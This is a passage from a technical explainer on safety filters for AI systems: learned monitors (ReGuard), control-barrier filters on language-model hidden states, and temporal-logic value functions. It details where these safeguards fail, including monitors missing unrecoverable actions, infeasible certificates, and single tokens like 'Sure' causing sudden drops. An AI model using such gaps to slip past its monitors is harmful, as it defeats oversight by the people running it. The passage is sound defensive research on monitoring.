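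ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other one. With the ordinary driver, about 10% of runs neither failed nor reached the goal, compared with less than 1% without ReGuard.

#### A backup that nobody has verified

These failure rates fall far short of the certainty that a controlled-invariant set would provide. ReGuard's monitor and backup are both learned, and nothing checks that the backup will work before the system relies on it. In the driving test, the monitor recognized only 56% of the actions from which the recovery policy could not save the car, and let the rest through.

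Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest that statistical tests could provide one after training. Their method also needs a simulator with reliable information about safety, and such a simulator is hard to build for many agent tasks.

### Barrier filters that keep text away from the edge

Control barrier functions limit how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe set. If h is the distance to the edge, the rule is

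dh/dt ≥ −α · h

With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 4 meters from a wall may approach it at no more than 2 meters per second, and at 1 meter, no more than 0.5 meters per second. The distance can keep shrinking, but it never reaches zero.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies this method to the hidden states of language models, using learned safety classifiers as the barriers. Its guarantees hold only if the classifiers correctly identify what is unsafe.

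A system that obeys the rule can come very close to the edge, where a small error in the classifier would make it unsafe. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a minimum distance from the edge, using a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches this distance.

Their theory describes a language model as a system whose state changes continuously across the network's layers. A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token's internal representation. The filter can change only the first token's representation, which influences the last token's through attention.

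In the experiments, the toxicity limit is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, so h is 0.5 minus the toxicity score and must stay above 0.1. The penalty is log(h / (h − 0.1)), which rises from about 0.4 at h = 0.3 to 2.4 at h = 0.11 and goes to infinity as h approaches 0.1. Whenever h is below a target of 0.3, the filter must reduce the penalty at a set rate, which raises h. Singh and colleagues prove that h then never falls below 0.3, or below its starting value if that was lower.

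#### When an input exists

At every moment, the filter needs an input u that satisfies a condition of the form

drift + gain · u ≥ bound

The drift is how the safety score would change without the filter, and the gain is how strongly the input affects that score. If the gain is zero, no input has any effect, but with any other gain, a large enough input satisfies the condition. For example, if the drift is 1 below the bound and the gain is 0.01, the input has to be at least 100.

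Singh and colleagues ensure a nonzero gain by making assumptions about the network and the classifier. Changes to the first token must be able to push the last token in every direction. The classifier must be smooth, and its score must respond to small changes in the last token. The input's size must also be unlimited, because with a limit of 50 the filter could not supply the 100 in the example.

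The assumption about the classifier can't hold everywhere. At the least toxic point, the score is at its minimum, so a very small change barely affects it. The proof therefore has to exclude regions around the safest possible text and around other points where the score is flat. The guarantee applies only until the system enters one of these regions.

The starting point also matters because the input affects h only indirectly and can't immediately reverse a rapid decline. If h starts below 0.3, it must already be rising fast enough. Singh and colleagues don't say what to do with a prompt that fails this test.

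When the gain is zero, the published algorithm leaves the system unchanged if the drift alone meets the bound. Otherwise, it reports that the certificate is "unavailable / infeasible". This is equivalent to a dead end, and the algorithm has no backup for it.

#### From continuous time to tokens

The proof assumes that the filter updates its input continuously, but a program can update it only at intervals. In the simulations, two of the 150 runs (1.3%) fell below the margin of 0.1, though none crossed the toxicity limit. The researchers suspect that the intervals are the cause but have not yet tested shorter ones.

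A larger gap between the theory and actual text generation is that the theory leaves out the step in which a model draws a token. A single token can make values and toxicity scores jump. In the running example, the word "Sure" lowers the value from 0.40 to 0.20 at once, and a filter that corrects gradual changes cannot correct the drop in time.

A barrier rule for tokens would have to limit the size of each jump, for example by requiring

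h(s + a) ≥ (1 − κ) · h(s)

with κ between 0 and 1. If h is the exact value minus the threshold c, and the prefix has a value of at least c, the averaging argument for value filters guarantees that some token satisfies this rule. At κ = 1, the rule is the ordinary value filter. A smaller κ would also block sudden drops. With a value of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the next token would need a value of at least 0.65. A toxicity score doesn't have this averaging property, so every possible next token could make it worse by more than the rule allows.

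The tested model was also far too small to write text. It had two tokens and one attention head, and each token was a point on a circle. Toxicity depended only on the angle between the second point and a fixed safe direction.

| | Ordinary barrier filter | Filter with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest distance to the toxicity limit | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Crossed the limit, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
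| Crossed the limit, disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the limit, disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Average size of the input | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The margin clearly helps against moderate disturbances, but the filter's inputs are about 56 times as large. Changes that large might well damage a real language model's text. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

### Keeping a goal possible without reaching it

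A filter can keep a safe action available forever while the system never finishes its task, as when a robot stands still. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that the system can still fail to finish even if the filter also blocks every action that makes the goal unreachable.

Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1. At each step, the system can choose either state, and its goal is to reach state 1 eventually. Suppose it starts in state 0 and always chooses to stay there. The goal remains one step away, so no choice makes it unreachable and the filter never intervenes. The system therefore never reaches state 1, even though the filter's values are exact.

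Rules that only forbid something don't have this problem. A robot that avoids a collision at every step never collides, which is all the rule requires. A goal is different because the robot must reach it eventually but has no deadline for doing so.

The guarantee therefore needs the extra assumption that any path along which the goal always remains possible also achieves it. So and colleagues prove that this holds if every goal has a deadline. In the example, suppose the system must reach state 1 within three steps. It can stay in state 0 twice, but staying on the third step would make the goal unreachable, so the filter forces it to move. The filter has to track the remaining time as part of the state, just as a grammar filter has to track the number of remaining tokens.

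The researchers also tested a filter of this kind in a grid world with two agents and on a small drone. The drone had to fetch a key before passing through doors, reach a worksite within 50 steps, and keep returning to two other places, without hitting a wall. Its controller tried only to reach the worksite. Without a filter, or with a filter that only prevented collisions, the drone crashed or got stuck. When the filter included all the goals, the drone completed the task. Some of these goals had no deadline, so the theorem about deadlines doesn't cover this result.

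A deadline can also bring back dead ends. If a model has 50 tokens left and the shortest acceptable answer needs 60, no next token can lead to an acceptable answer in time, so the filter is at a dead end before the answer begins.
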